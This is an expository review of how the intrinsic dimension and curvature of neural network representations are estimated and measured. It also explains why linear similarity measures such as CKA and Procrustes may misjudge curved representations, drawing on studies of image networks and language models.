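# Intrinsic Dimension, Curved Representations and the Limits of Linear Similarity Measures

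## Representations as shapes, and the argument against linear comparison

To find out whether two neural networks have learned the same thing, researchers often give both the same inputs and record the activations of an internal layer in each. They then compute a score, called a representational similarity measure, for how well the two sets of activations match. Most common measures detect only linear correspondence, meaning a match that appears after one set of activations is rotated or otherwise linearly transformed. Studies of the geometry of activations have cast doubt on this practice. According to these studies, activations lie near curved, low-dimensional surfaces in a much higher-dimensional space, and a linear score can misjudge how two curved surfaces are related.

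### From activations to points

A neural network is a chain of layers, each made of units. A unit combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. A layer of 512 units therefore turns one input, such as a photograph, into a list of 512 numbers, called the input's activation vector. This vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, so ten thousand photographs give ten thousand points. Neuroscientists represent brain activity in the same way, with the firing rate of one neuron on each axis. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) call this space the state space in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*.

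The set of activation vectors that one layer produces for a set of inputs is a representation. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as a matrix with N rows and D columns, where N is the number of inputs and D the number of units. Row i is the point for input i, and column j lists the activations of unit j across all the inputs. A similarity measure takes two such matrices, computed from the same inputs in the same order, and returns one number. The matrices must agree in their rows but can differ in their columns, since one network may have a wider layer than the other. (Some measures do need equal widths, and then researchers adjust the matrices first.)

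Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare representations to ask whether one architecture learns similar representations from different random starting weights, which layers of different architectures correspond, and how much the training data matters. Klabunde and colleagues list other uses, including studies that compare supervised with unsupervised training and studies of distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Other studies compare networks trained on images with networks trained on text, or networks with brains. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, for instance, reports that models which generalise better also align more closely with one another and with human neural activity.

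We cannot answer these questions from outputs alone because, as Klabunde and colleagues point out, two networks can give similar answers from dissimilar representations or different answers from similar ones.

A researcher also cannot compare the two matrices entry by entry, because the units of a layer have no natural order and there is no reason for unit 7 in one network to match unit 7 in another. The arrangement of the points may still carry over. Kornblith and colleagues trained two networks of identical architecture from different random starting weights, then gave both networks the test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They plotted each network's points along its first two principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in activation space along which the points spread most widely. When they coloured every image by its position in the first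 network's plot, the colours formed a similar pattern in the second, so the two clouds of points had much the same shape.

### Manifolds and their dimensions

A cloud of points can fill the space around it or occupy only a small part of it. Suppose a camera circles an object on a table. Each picture may have a million pixels, but the pictures differ only in the camera's angle, and after a full turn they return to the first one. The activation vectors of a layer that receives these pictures also trace a loop. The layer computes its activations from the picture alone, so a layer of any commonly used kind cannot turn variation along one coordinate into variation along two.

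Such a loop is a manifold, a set of points that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when seen close up. A short enough piece of a loop looks like a straight line, and a small enough patch of a globe looks like a flat map. The ambient dimension is the number of units in the layer, which is also the number of coordinates in each activation vector. It does not depend on the data. The intrinsic dimension, or ID, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the manifold. The linear dimension is the number of principal components needed to capture a chosen share of the variance, the total spread of the points about their mean. The share used here is 90%, but studies differ. Jazayeri and Ostojic give 80% as a common threshold and call this quantity the embedding dimension.

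A circle in a plane has an ID of 1, because one angle locates each of its points. Its linear dimension is 2, because the points spread equally in both directions of the plane and a single principal component captures only half of the variance. If the loop also twists out of the plane, the linear dimension can rise further while the ID stays at 1. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe an example in mice. Chaudhuri and colleagues analysed recordings of head-direction cells, neurons whose activity tracks the way the animal is facing, and found the activity arranged around a ring, with position on the ring giving the direction of the head. The ring was twisted, and its linear dimension was much larger than one.

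The standard example with an ID of 2 is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up. Two distances, one along the sheet and one across it, are enough to locate any point. But the rolled sheet extends in three directions, so its linear dimension is 3.

Linear dimension depends on proportions as well as on bending, as a simpler roll shows. A sheet 2π long and 2 wide, with points spread evenly over it, can be bent once round into a cylinder of radius 1. The cylinder's three principal components hold 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the variance, so its linear dimension is 3. When the sheet is flat, its length alone accounts for about 91% of the variance, so its linear dimension is 1, though it would be 2 at a threshold of 95%. The ID is 2 in every case. Linear dimension can therefore be lower or higher than the ID, but only a higher value is evidence of bending. A flat manifold never needs more principal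 components than its ID, so if the linear dimension exceeds the ID and noise is not the cause, the manifold must bend.

The discussion so far treats the manifold as a continuous surface, but a network given ten thousand inputs produces ten thousand separate points. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) lists this among the difficulties of measuring intrinsic dimension, since the measurement assumes a smooth manifold but has only a discrete sample.

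### Two senses of "curved"

A rolled sheet is curved in the sense that it bends through the space around it. Rolling does not stretch the sheet, though, and a line drawn on it keeps its length. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, give the algebra for the cylinder. Label each point of the sheet by two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, both running from −1 to 1. On the flat sheet the point sits at

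(πx₁, x₂, 0),

and on the rolled sheet at

(cos πx₁, sin πx₁, x₂).

A very small step of size s in x₁ moves the point a distance πs on the flat sheet. On the rolled sheet, the same step moves the point by −πs·sin πx₁ along one axis and πs·cos πx₁ along another. By Pythagoras, these combine to a distance of πs, because sin² + cos² = 1. A step of size s in x₂ has length s on both sheets and stays at right angles to the step in x₁. Every path along the sheet is a sum of such steps, so rolling doesn't change its length. Rolling does change straight-line distances through the surrounding space. For example, the two ends of the strip are 2π apart on the flat sheet but touch on the cylinder.

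A sphere is curved in a stronger sense than a Swiss roll, because it can't be flattened without stretching or tearing. This is why every flat map of the Earth distorts some distances. A sphere's curvature affects even measurements made within the surface. For example, a route from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and straight back to the pole forms a triangle with three right angles. Its angles add up to 270 degrees, whereas those of a triangle on a flat surface or a Swiss roll add up to 180.

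Extrinsic geometry is how a manifold sits in activation space, measured by straight-line distances and angles between activation vectors. Intrinsic geometry consists of the lengths and angles measured along the manifold, and bending without stretching leaves it unchanged. The flat sheet and the Swiss roll therefore have the same intrinsic geometry but different extrinsic geometry, while the sphere differs from both intrinsically. Comparing ID with linear dimension can detect bending but cannot show whether the manifold could be unrolled, because the Swiss roll and a spherical shell both have an ID of 2 and a linear dimension of 3.

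### The argument

The case against linear comparison runs as follows.

1. Representations have low intrinsic dimension.
2. They are curved.
3. Common similarity measures register only linear correspondence.
4. The scores of these measures can therefore mislead about whether two networks encode the same thing.

The claims that representations are low-dimensional and curved owe much to Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Dimension of Data Representations in Deep Neural Networks*. In trained networks, they found an intrinsic dimension (ID) orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units. They concluded that networks able to generalise turn their data into "low-dimensional, but not necessarily flat manifolds". This wording is cautious about curvature, and *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) treats high curvature as their conjecture and re-examines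 whether image networks learn flat or highly curved manifolds. Schulte (2026) challenges the claim of low dimension, arguing in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the common estimators do not track the true ID.

Premise 3 applies to measures such as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds directions in two representations along which the inputs' positions are most correlated. Its variant SVCCA first discards the minor principal components. Procrustes similarity rotates one cloud of points onto another and measures the remaining mismatch. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is usually linear, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the similarities between pairs of inputs in one representation match those in the other.

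Umar and Laio (2026) chose their comparison method on the basis of this argument. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, they studied how noise and the amount of training data affect the match between separately trained networks. They compared which inputs are neighbours in each network rather than using CKA or SVCCA, which they call "ill-suited" to highly curved manifolds because such measures test for correspondences "expressible by a linear transformation". They cite the 2019 paper, which Laio co-authored, for the curvature and did not measure it in their own networks.

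Low dimension matters to the argument because a manifold whose ID equals the ambient dimension fills a region of its space and has no spare direction to bend into. When a manifold can bend, extrinsic curvature alone can make linear similarity measures misleading. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino point out that a flat sheet and a Swiss roll are highly dissimilar under Procrustes and CKA, although all lengths and angles along the two are identical. They also construct the opposite case, in which the Procrustes distance between two sheets shrinks towards zero although their intrinsic geometry differs. Every point of one sheet lies within a tiny distance of its counterpart in the other, but a fine and rapid distortion of the second sheet stretches small steps very unequally in different directions.

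A linear measure can still be accurate when representations are curved. If two networks roll the sheet up in the same way, a rotation maps one roll onto the other, and the measure reports a perfect match. Linear scores become unreliable when two networks bend the same manifold differently. Evidence of curvature is therefore not enough to show that linear scores between real networks are wrong, and the step from premise 2 to premise 4 also needs evidence that those networks differ in how they bend the manifold.

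The argument also depends on what counts as "the same". A low similarity score for the sheet and the roll is misleading only if we think the two encode the same thing. Klabunde and colleagues make this choice explicit by first picking a group of transformations that should not count as differences. Two representations are equivalent if some transformation in the group turns one into the other, and a suitable measure ignores exactly the transformations in the group. The right group depends on the purpose. Rotations usually seem harmless, but in word embeddings built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", a rotation would destroy the meaning of that axis.

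There is a reason to ignore linear transformations but no others when comparing representations. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA, argued that a linear layer placed directly afterwards could undo any invertible linear transformation, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. A linear layer could not undo rolling. Each unit computes a weighted sum of activations before applying its nonlinearity, and such a sum can recover a point's position along a flat strip but not along a tightly wound roll, because the path along the roll circles repeatedly. Anyone who asks what the next layer can extract in one linear step therefore has grounds to call the sheet and the roll different, and to accept the low score as correct.

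Other standards are looser. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino discount bending because they hold that intrinsic geometry reveals more about a network's computation than the way the manifold sits in activation space does. Umar and Laio count two representations as aligned if the neighbours of an input in one predict its neighbours in the other. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, move towards topology, the properties that survive any continuous stretching, such as whether a loop is closed. An even looser standard would say that two layers encode the same thing whenever the activations of each could in principle be computed from those of the other. A measure built on that standard would give a perfect score to any two layers that keep all the inputs apart.

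## How intrinsic dimension is estimated, and what was found in trained networks

The premise that representations have low intrinsic dimension rests on estimates based on the spacing between points. If points lie evenly along a curve, doubling the search radius around one point roughly doubles the number of neighbors found. On a surface the number roughly quadruples, and on a d-dimensional manifold it grows by a factor of about 2^d. Researchers can therefore estimate d from how fast the number of neighbors grows with the radius.

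The number of points needed to count neighbours in this way grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) proposed TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Ansuini and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2019.

### The TwoNN estimator

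Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ = r₂/r₁. This ratio is never below 1, and its typical size depends on the dimension. In a high-dimensional ball, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface, so a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far away and μ is close to 1. On a curve, the second neighbour is often several times as far away as the first.

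To make this exact, imagine a ball that grows outwards from the point. On a d-dimensional manifold a small ball of radius r has volume c·r^d, where c depends only on d. By the time the ball reaches the first neighbour it has swept out a volume V₁, and between the first neighbour and the second it sweeps out a further volume V₂:

V₁ = c·r₁^d

V₂ = c·(r₂^d − r₁^d)

Suppose that the points fall at random, with the same density throughout this small region. V₁ and V₂ then behave like the waiting times between raindrops: they are independent of each other, and both follow an exponential distribution whose mean is one divided by the density. Dividing V₂ by V₁ removes c and leaves

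V₂/V₁ = μ^d − 1.

The division removes the density as well. The ratio of two such waiting times exceeds any number t with probability 1/(1 + t), whether the rain is heavy or light. Setting t = m^d − 1 shows that μ exceeds m with probability m^(−d), which corresponds to the probability density

f(μ) = d·μ^−(d+1).

The only remaining unknown is the intrinsic dimension, d. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred.

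Given the ratios μ₁ to μ_N from N points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. If we treat the ratios as independent, their joint probability density is the product of the N individual densities, and its logarithm is

N·log d − (d + 1)·Σ log μᵢ.

This is largest where its derivative, N/d − Σ log μᵢ, equals zero, so

d = N / Σ log μᵢ.

If five points have ratios 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 1.05 and 1.3, the natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.095, 0.182, 0.405, 0.049 and 0.262, which add up to about 0.99. Dividing 5 by this sum gives an estimated ID of about 5.0. Five points are far too few in practice, because the relative error for N points is roughly 1/√N, which is about 45% for five points and about 2% for 2,000.

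A few large ratios can pull the estimate down. Without the ratio of 1.5, the same example gives 6.8. Facco and colleagues guarded against this by fitting a line. If F is the share of points with a ratio of at most μ, the formula above implies that −log(1 − F) equals d·log μ, so plotting −log(1 − F) against log μ should give a straight line through the origin with slope d. They discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios before fitting the line. In a 20-dimensional test set with many extreme outliers, discarding these points raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16, while the estimates for test sets with fewer such outliers hardly changed.

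### Bending, noise and sample size

Bending has little effect on TwoNN because a small enough piece of a curved manifold is almost flat. On a circle, the straight line between two points a tenth of a radius apart is only 0.04% shorter than the arc between them. Facco and colleagues estimated an ID of 2.01 from 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, whose true ID is 2. The number of units in the layer has no direct effect, since TwoNN uses only the distances between points. Ansuini and colleagues checked this by placing artificial data of known ID in a space of 100,000 dimensions, and found no significant loss of accuracy.

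Both advantages depend on having close neighbours. If 2,500 points fill a square, neighbouring points are about a fiftieth of its width apart. In a 20-dimensional cube, the same number of points leaves gaps of about two-thirds of the width. A neighbourhood that large can include noticeable bends, changes in density and the edges of the data. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a doctoral thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) tested the effect with 32,000 points spread evenly through cubes of known dimension. The estimate was 1.97 for the two-dimensional cube but only 34 for the 50-dimensional one.

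Noise causes the opposite error, making the estimate too high. If points on a sheet are each shifted slightly at random in twenty other directions, the data is still two-dimensional for most purposes, but at distances smaller than the shifts the points spread in all directions. Adding data can therefore make the estimate worse, because the nearest neighbours get closer until the distances between them reflect mostly noise. To check for this, Facco and colleagues recomputed the estimate on random subsets of the data, where points are farther apart, and looked for a range of subset sizes over which it stayed constant. For a noisy plane of 50,000 points, the estimate levelled off at 2 in subsets of about 1,000 points and rose in larger ones. For 1,032 images of the handwritten digit 2, it levelled off at 13.4 in subsets of 300 to 500.

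The Levina–Bickel estimator can use more neighbours than TwoNN. It compares a point's distance to its (k+1)th neighbour with its distances to each of the k nearer ones, averages the logarithms of these k ratios, and takes the reciprocal of that average as the estimated ID at that point. David MacKay later showed that the pointwise estimates should be combined into a single figure by averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result. With k = 1, this gives exactly N / Σ log μᵢ, the TwoNN formula. A larger k makes the estimate steadier but enlarges the neighbourhood, so curvature and uneven density affect the estimate more.

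Gride, which Doimo presents as an extension of TwoNN, estimates dimension from the ratio between a point's distances to its 2k-th and k-th nearest neighbours. With k = 1 it is the same as TwoNN. Increasing k to 2, 4, 8 and so on widens the neighbourhood without discarding any points, so Gride can replace subsampling as a way to test how the estimate changes with scale. On a noisy spiral, whose correct dimension is one, TwoNN with subsampling still favoured two when the distance between neighbours was about four times the size of the noise, while Gride already favoured one at about three times.

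### Fourteen image networks

Ansuini and colleagues studied fourteen convolutional networks, which process an image by passing small filters across it. Other researchers had trained them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. One was AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012. Eight came from the VGG family and five from the ResNet family, whose deepest member has 152 layers. Ansuini's team gave each network 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories (koalas, butterflies and five breeds of dog). They estimated the ID of each category separately at selected layers and averaged the seven results.

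The estimated ID rose through the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the VGG and ResNet networks, it peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through and ended at around ten. The authors call this profile a "hunchback". When they plotted ID against relative depth, the curves for networks of very different sizes nearly coincided, although AlexNet's rise was less pronounced. Even the peak ID is far smaller than the number of units in a layer. The early pooling layers of VGG-16, for example, have between 200,000 and 800,000 units each.

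They also adapted VGG-16 to a simpler set of 1,440 computer-generated images of 40 objects, each seen from 36 viewpoints. At the fourth pooling layer, which has about 100,000 units, the estimated ID was about 19, and it was stable across a wide range of subsample sizes. But they warn that TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20, so they treat all their higher values as lower bounds. The peaks of 100 to 120 are therefore evidence only that the dimension is low compared with the size of the layer.

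The rise in the early layers needs an explanation, because the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next. Ansuini and colleagues suspected that some property of the images irrelevant to the task was dominating the distances between inputs. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. A small network trained on the original images showed no early rise. They then brightened each image by its own random amount, applied equally to all its pixels. The estimated ID of the inputs fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified about 98% correctly, but its ID profile rose and fell like those of the large networks.

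They attribute this to the added brightness, which stretches the data along a single direction. The early layers remove this variation, so the differences between digits have more influence on which images are neighbours. They suggest that brightness and contrast have the same effect in ordinary photographs. The experiment also shows that the estimate can differ from the true intrinsic dimension. Adding an independent source of variation cannot reduce the number of coordinates needed to describe the images, yet the estimate fell by ten. With a limited number of images, TwoNN detects the directions in which the images vary at the scale of the distance between neighbours, and it can miss directions in which they vary much less.

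### Dimension, accuracy and training

Ansuini and colleagues estimated the ID of the last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images drawn from all the ImageNet categories together. It ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, while the layers had between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with a lower ID tended to make fewer mistakes. Across the fourteen networks, the correlation between ID and top-5 test error (the share of test images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses) was 0.94. Within the ResNet family alone, it was 0.99.

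The correlation between low ID in the last hidden layer and high accuracy comes from a small number of architectures, and the more accurate ones also differ from the rest in depth and design. The same researchers looked for this relation within a single architecture by training a version of VGG-16 fifty times on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, each time from different random starting weights. The correlation between ID and accuracy was −0.003. They attribute this to how little accuracy varied among the fifty networks, and conclude that the relation on ImageNet comes mostly from differences in architecture. Doimo tested whether the relation holds between categories within one network. Among 895 ImageNet categories in ResNet-152, the estimated ID at the output ranged from 13 to 29 but had very little correlation with how accurately the network classified each category.

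To test how much of the hunchback profile comes from the architecture alone, Ansuini and colleagues ran VGG-16 with random weights and found a nearly flat ID profile. They explain that a layer with random weights acts much like a rotation, which leaves distances unchanged, so the low ID of the input persists. Training raised the ID of the middle layers considerably and lowered that of the last hidden layer. The growing size of the early layers cannot account for the peak either, since the ID in the trained network kept rising after the number of units had begun to fall.

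Intrinsic dimension can fall with depth even in an untrained network. In an untrained ResNet-152, Doimo found that the estimate fell from 45 after the first convolution to 18 in the later layers. The peak was missing there too. It appeared during training, within the first 8 to 13 of 90 passes through the data. In both studies, therefore, the peak came from training.

Ansuini and colleagues also shuffled the MNIST labels at random, so that an image of a 3 might be labelled 8, to separate learning a general rule from memorising examples. The small network learned every wrong label in the training set but could do no better than chance on new images. Its ID grew through the second half of the network, whereas with correct labels it fell towards the output. In the output layer it almost reached ten, the maximum possible for a layer with ten units. At least in this small network, fitting the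 training data is therefore not enough to produce the compression in the final layers, and the labels also have to follow a pattern that the network can learn.

### Flat or curved

Ansuini and colleagues tested whether these low-dimensional manifolds were also curved by comparing the estimated ID with the linear dimension at the 90% threshold. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the linear dimension was about 200 and the estimated ID about 18. Across the layers and networks they examined, the linear dimension was ten to a hundred times the ID.

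The choice of 90% is arbitrary, so the researchers also looked at how the variance declined from one component to the next. For a flat 18-dimensional sheet, the variance would drop sharply after the 18th component. Instead, it declined smoothly, which they interpreted as a sign of a nonlinear manifold. This evidence is limited, because noise spread over many directions could also smooth out the drop and increase the number of components.

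Another possible objection is that TwoNN simply returns low numbers for data of this kind. To test this, they generated artificial points from a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional form of the bell curve, with the same covariance as the real activations. Covariance records how much each unit varies and how each pair of units varies together. Principal component analysis uses only the covariance, so the artificial points had the same principal components as the real ones and the same variance along each. If covariance fully described the real representation, TwoNN would have given similar results for both sets.

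The intrinsic dimension (ID) estimate for the real activations was low and stayed stable as the number of images changed, while the estimate for the artificial points was a hundred times larger and grew with the sample. The low ID of the real activations must therefore come from dependencies between units that covariance does not capture. The test rules out a single flat sheet with a Gaussian spread of points, but it does not measure how sharply the manifold bends. A set of separate flat clusters, tilted in different directions, could also combine a low ID with a high linear dimension, and only direct measurements of curvature can distinguish them from a curved manifold.

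The linear dimension also did not reflect the effect of training. Its profile across the layers of VGG-16 looked much the same with random weights as with trained ones, whereas training changed the ID profile from nearly flat to hunchbacked. Ansuini and colleagues therefore propose that deep networks reach separable representations mainly by reducing the ID, and that flattening may not be a general goal of the computation. In theories of biological vision, by contrast, the brain gradually flattens the tangled manifolds of different objects until a flat boundary can separate them.

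### Other image networks

Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, had already estimated the ID of features from trained networks by a different method. They linked each point to its neighbours and measured the distance between two points as the shortest route through these links, which follows the curve of the manifold. They then found the dimension of the sphere whose distribution of distances best matched the one they had measured. For two face-recognition networks, they estimated an ID of 16 for SphereFace's 512-dimensional features and 12 for FaceNet's 128-dimensional features. Their estimate for the 512-dimensional image features of ResNet-34 was 19, within the range that Ansuini and colleagues later reported for last hidden layers.

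Gong and colleagues also tested whether so few coordinates were enough. They trained another network to compress the features to the estimated number of dimensions while preserving the distances between points. On 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy was 77.0% with 19 coordinates and 83.4% with all 512. On a face-matching benchmark, with the threshold set to accept 0.1% of non-matching pairs, the system recognised 59.75% of matching pairs with 16 coordinates and 71.26% with 512. The compressed features kept most of the useful information with about one-thirtieth of the coordinates. The loss could mean that the estimated ID was too low or that the compressing network was imperfect, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

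Estimates agree less well for the middle layers. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, trained six VGG and ResNet architectures on eleven datasets, seven of them medical. Each network learned to distinguish two classes using at most 1,750 training images. The researchers used the Levina–Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours, following work by Phil Pope and colleagues on the ID of image datasets themselves. The average peak ID was 39 for both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 14 for MNIST. In the medical datasets it ranged from 6 for prostate scans to 34 for chest X-rays.

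The ImageNet figure is well below the 100 to 120 that Ansuini and colleagues found in the same families of network. The two studies differed in the estimator, the number of neighbours, the training task and the mixture of images, so neither is necessarily mistaken, but a peak ID means little without the procedure that produced it. The rise and fall of ID with depth was more consistent, though the position of the peak varied. Konz and Mazurowski found the peak on average 57% of the way through networks trained on natural images and 35% of the way through those trained on medical images. The peak ID was roughly double the estimated ID of the raw images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89 across datasets.

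Doimo used 90,000 ImageNet photographs, far more than earlier studies, and again found a hunchback profile in ResNet-152, with its peak at layer 34 and an estimated ID of about 20 at the output. The estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew, and fell most where the ID was high. This is another reason to trust the low values in the late layers more than the height of the peak.

Not every network shows the hunchback. Doimo also examined Image GPT, which generates images one pixel at a time and is trained without category labels. The small version had a single peak, but the large one had two, with a minimum of about 24 in the middle layers and a second peak of about 28 near the end. The ID at the output was close to that at the input, as one might expect of a network trained to generate realistic images. Features from the middle layers, where the ID was lowest, were also the most useful for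 classifying images. The ID of a classification network may fall at the output because it must have such features there.

### Language models

Language models show an even wider gap between intrinsic and linear dimension. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They fed the models short sequences of words and recorded the activation vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word). TwoNN gave IDs in the tens at most layers, while the linear dimension, measured as the number of components needed for 99% of the variance, was in the thousands. This threshold is stricter than the 90% used by Ansuini and colleagues, which makes the gap look larger. Earlier studies they cite, including one by Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues, had also found IDs far below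 the number of units in language models.

The choice of threshold matters less when Lee and colleagues compare models of different sizes. On ordinary text, linear dimension rose by about 0.81 for each additional unit in a layer, while ID rose by only 0.002. A wider model therefore spreads its activations over more directions, but the number of coordinates that describe them locally stays nearly constant. Lee and colleagues suggest that models that perform well enough recover the text's underlying degrees of freedom.

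The researchers used artificial sentences built from a fixed template to test what affects the ID. Each sentence had twelve slots, and each slot took one of fifty words. In some versions, neighbouring slots were tied together so that one choice fixed up to four words, which reduced the number of independent choices from twelve to as few as three. The estimated ID was higher when more choices were independent. In trained models, it was about 25 higher with twelve independent choices than with three. The ID therefore rose by more than one for each added choice, perhaps because a choice among fifty words can vary the activations in more than one direction.

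Shuffling the words within each sentence lowered the ID and raised the linear dimension. Lee and colleagues take the ID to reflect mainly the meaning of a sentence, which shuffling destroys, and the linear dimension to reflect the variety of word combinations. They note that Emily Cheng and colleagues had found the same fall in ID with shuffled passages from Pythia's training text. The fall appeared only after about 1,000 training steps, shortly before the models' scores on language tasks began to climb. As in the image networks, the change in ID depended on training and not on the architecture alone.

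*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) extends the measurements to models that reason step by step. It treats the successive activation vectors a model produces while working through a problem as a path. It reports an ID of about 20 to 25 for these paths regardless of the subject or the size of the model, but the overall dimensionality varied greatly between conditions. Lee and colleagues found the same combination of a stable local dimension and a variable global one for single sentences.

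Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, derived a new measure of dimension by applying TwoNN to an idealised Gaussian cloud that spreads by different amounts along different axes. By this measure, the dimension fell as activations passed through BERT, an early language model, and through a small model from DeepSeek. The finding fits the broader pattern of compression, but it has limited bearing on curvature, because a Gaussian cloud has no bends and Hadfield calls the Gaussian model a strong assumption. He also reports that TwoNN underestimated the dimension of synthetic data whose true dimension was known.

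## Whether the estimates measure the true dimension

In most trained networks, the estimated intrinsic dimension rises through the early layers and falls later. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise proves the estimates wrong, because no ordinary layer can increase the true dimension. Researchers already treated high estimates as lower bounds and relied on how the estimates change across layers, but Schulte and Rügamer dispute that pattern as well.

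### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

The argument needs a definition of dimension that does not depend on a sample. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that the activation vector of a random input falls within a distance r of the point x. The pointwise dimension at x is the limit of

log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

as r shrinks to zero. If points are spread evenly over a unit square, a small disc of radius r has probability πr², and the expression equals 2 + log π / log r. This is 1.75 at r = 0.01 and 1.92 at r = 0.000001, and it reaches 2 only in the limit. TwoNN, Gride and the Levina–Bickel estimator all aim at this quantity.

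A map is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. Doubling every coordinate is Lipschitz with L = 2. Taking square roots of numbers between 0 and 1 is not Lipschitz, because near zero it stretches distances by arbitrarily large factors. Linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, pooling and normalisation are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them. Self-attention, which transformers use to combine information from different tokens, is Lipschitz on bounded inputs but not on all possible inputs. The exceptions are operations whose output jumps, such as rounding activations to a few fixed levels.

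Schulte and Rügamer prove that a Lipschitz map cannot raise the pointwise dimension. Suppose the map sends x to y. Every point within ρ of x lands within Lρ of y, so the larger ball around y has at least as much probability as the ball around x:

ν(B(y, Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)),

where ν gives probabilities after the map. Now take logarithms and divide by log(Lρ), which is negative when ρ is small and therefore reverses the inequality:

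log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L).

As ρ approaches zero, log ρ tends to minus infinity while log L stays fixed, so L no longer affects the limit. The left side tends to the dimension after the map, and the right side tends to the dimension before it.

Each layer of a network is such a map, so the dimension can only stay the same or fall between input and output.

### The conflict with the estimates

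The rise in estimated ID seen in image networks also occurs in language models. Schulte and Rügamer fed 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They recorded the activation vector at the last token in every layer and applied Gride at six neighbourhood sizes. The estimates increased in all three models, most clearly in the early layers.

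An estimator that always returned half the true dimension would be biased, but its estimates would still never rise from one layer to the next. The actual estimates do rise, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that they are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension, even for comparing one layer with another. This conclusion is stronger than their theorem, which shows only that the estimates put some layers in the wrong order or give different values to layers of equal dimension. An estimator could make such mistakes and still distinguish a dimension of 20 from one of 2,000.

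Mixing several manifolds does not explain the rise. Photographs of koalas and butterflies may lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions, and Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence from Bradley Brown and colleagues that common image datasets have this structure. But pointwise dimension depends only on a point's immediate surroundings, so the proof holds on each manifold separately. In ResNet-34, the estimates also rose for single ImageNet categories.

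The shortfall in high dimensions is a separate problem. Schulte and Rügamer sampled 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN and Levina–Bickel fell further short as the dimension grew, regardless of the number of neighbours used. A solid ball is flat, so curvature cannot be the cause. As in Doimo's cubes, even the nearest neighbours are far apart in high dimensions.

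Schulte and Rügamer also calculate that the true dimension for language models is exactly zero. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so all possible prompts can be listed one by one, and each produces a single point at each position. Any point that can occur therefore has some positive probability c. A ball of radius r around it has probability at least c however small r is, and log c / log r tends to zero as r shrinks.

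They exempt images from this result because light varies continuously and a digital file only approximates it. The result for text is correct, but it is a stronger objection to the definition than to the estimates. If the true dimension is zero in every layer of every language model, it is useless for comparing layers or models. A row of printed dots also has dimension zero under this definition, although for most purposes it is a line.

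### What the estimates may reflect

Schulte and Rügamer examined the distances between neighbours to find out why the estimates rose. In the language models, distances to the nearest neighbour and to the 64th both grew with depth, and in the early layers they grew by similar amounts. Adding the same amount to two distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate. For example, if every point's two nearest neighbours were at distances 1 and 1.1, TwoNN would give an estimate of 10.5. Adding 4 to both distances would raise the estimate to 50.5.

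The number of units could not explain this growth, since every layer of these models had 4,096. The angles between activation vectors could not explain it either, since the vectors' average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia. The vectors did get longer as the distances grew, both in the language models and in vision transformers. In convolutional networks the vectors tended to get shorter, though distances to different neighbours still rose and fell together.

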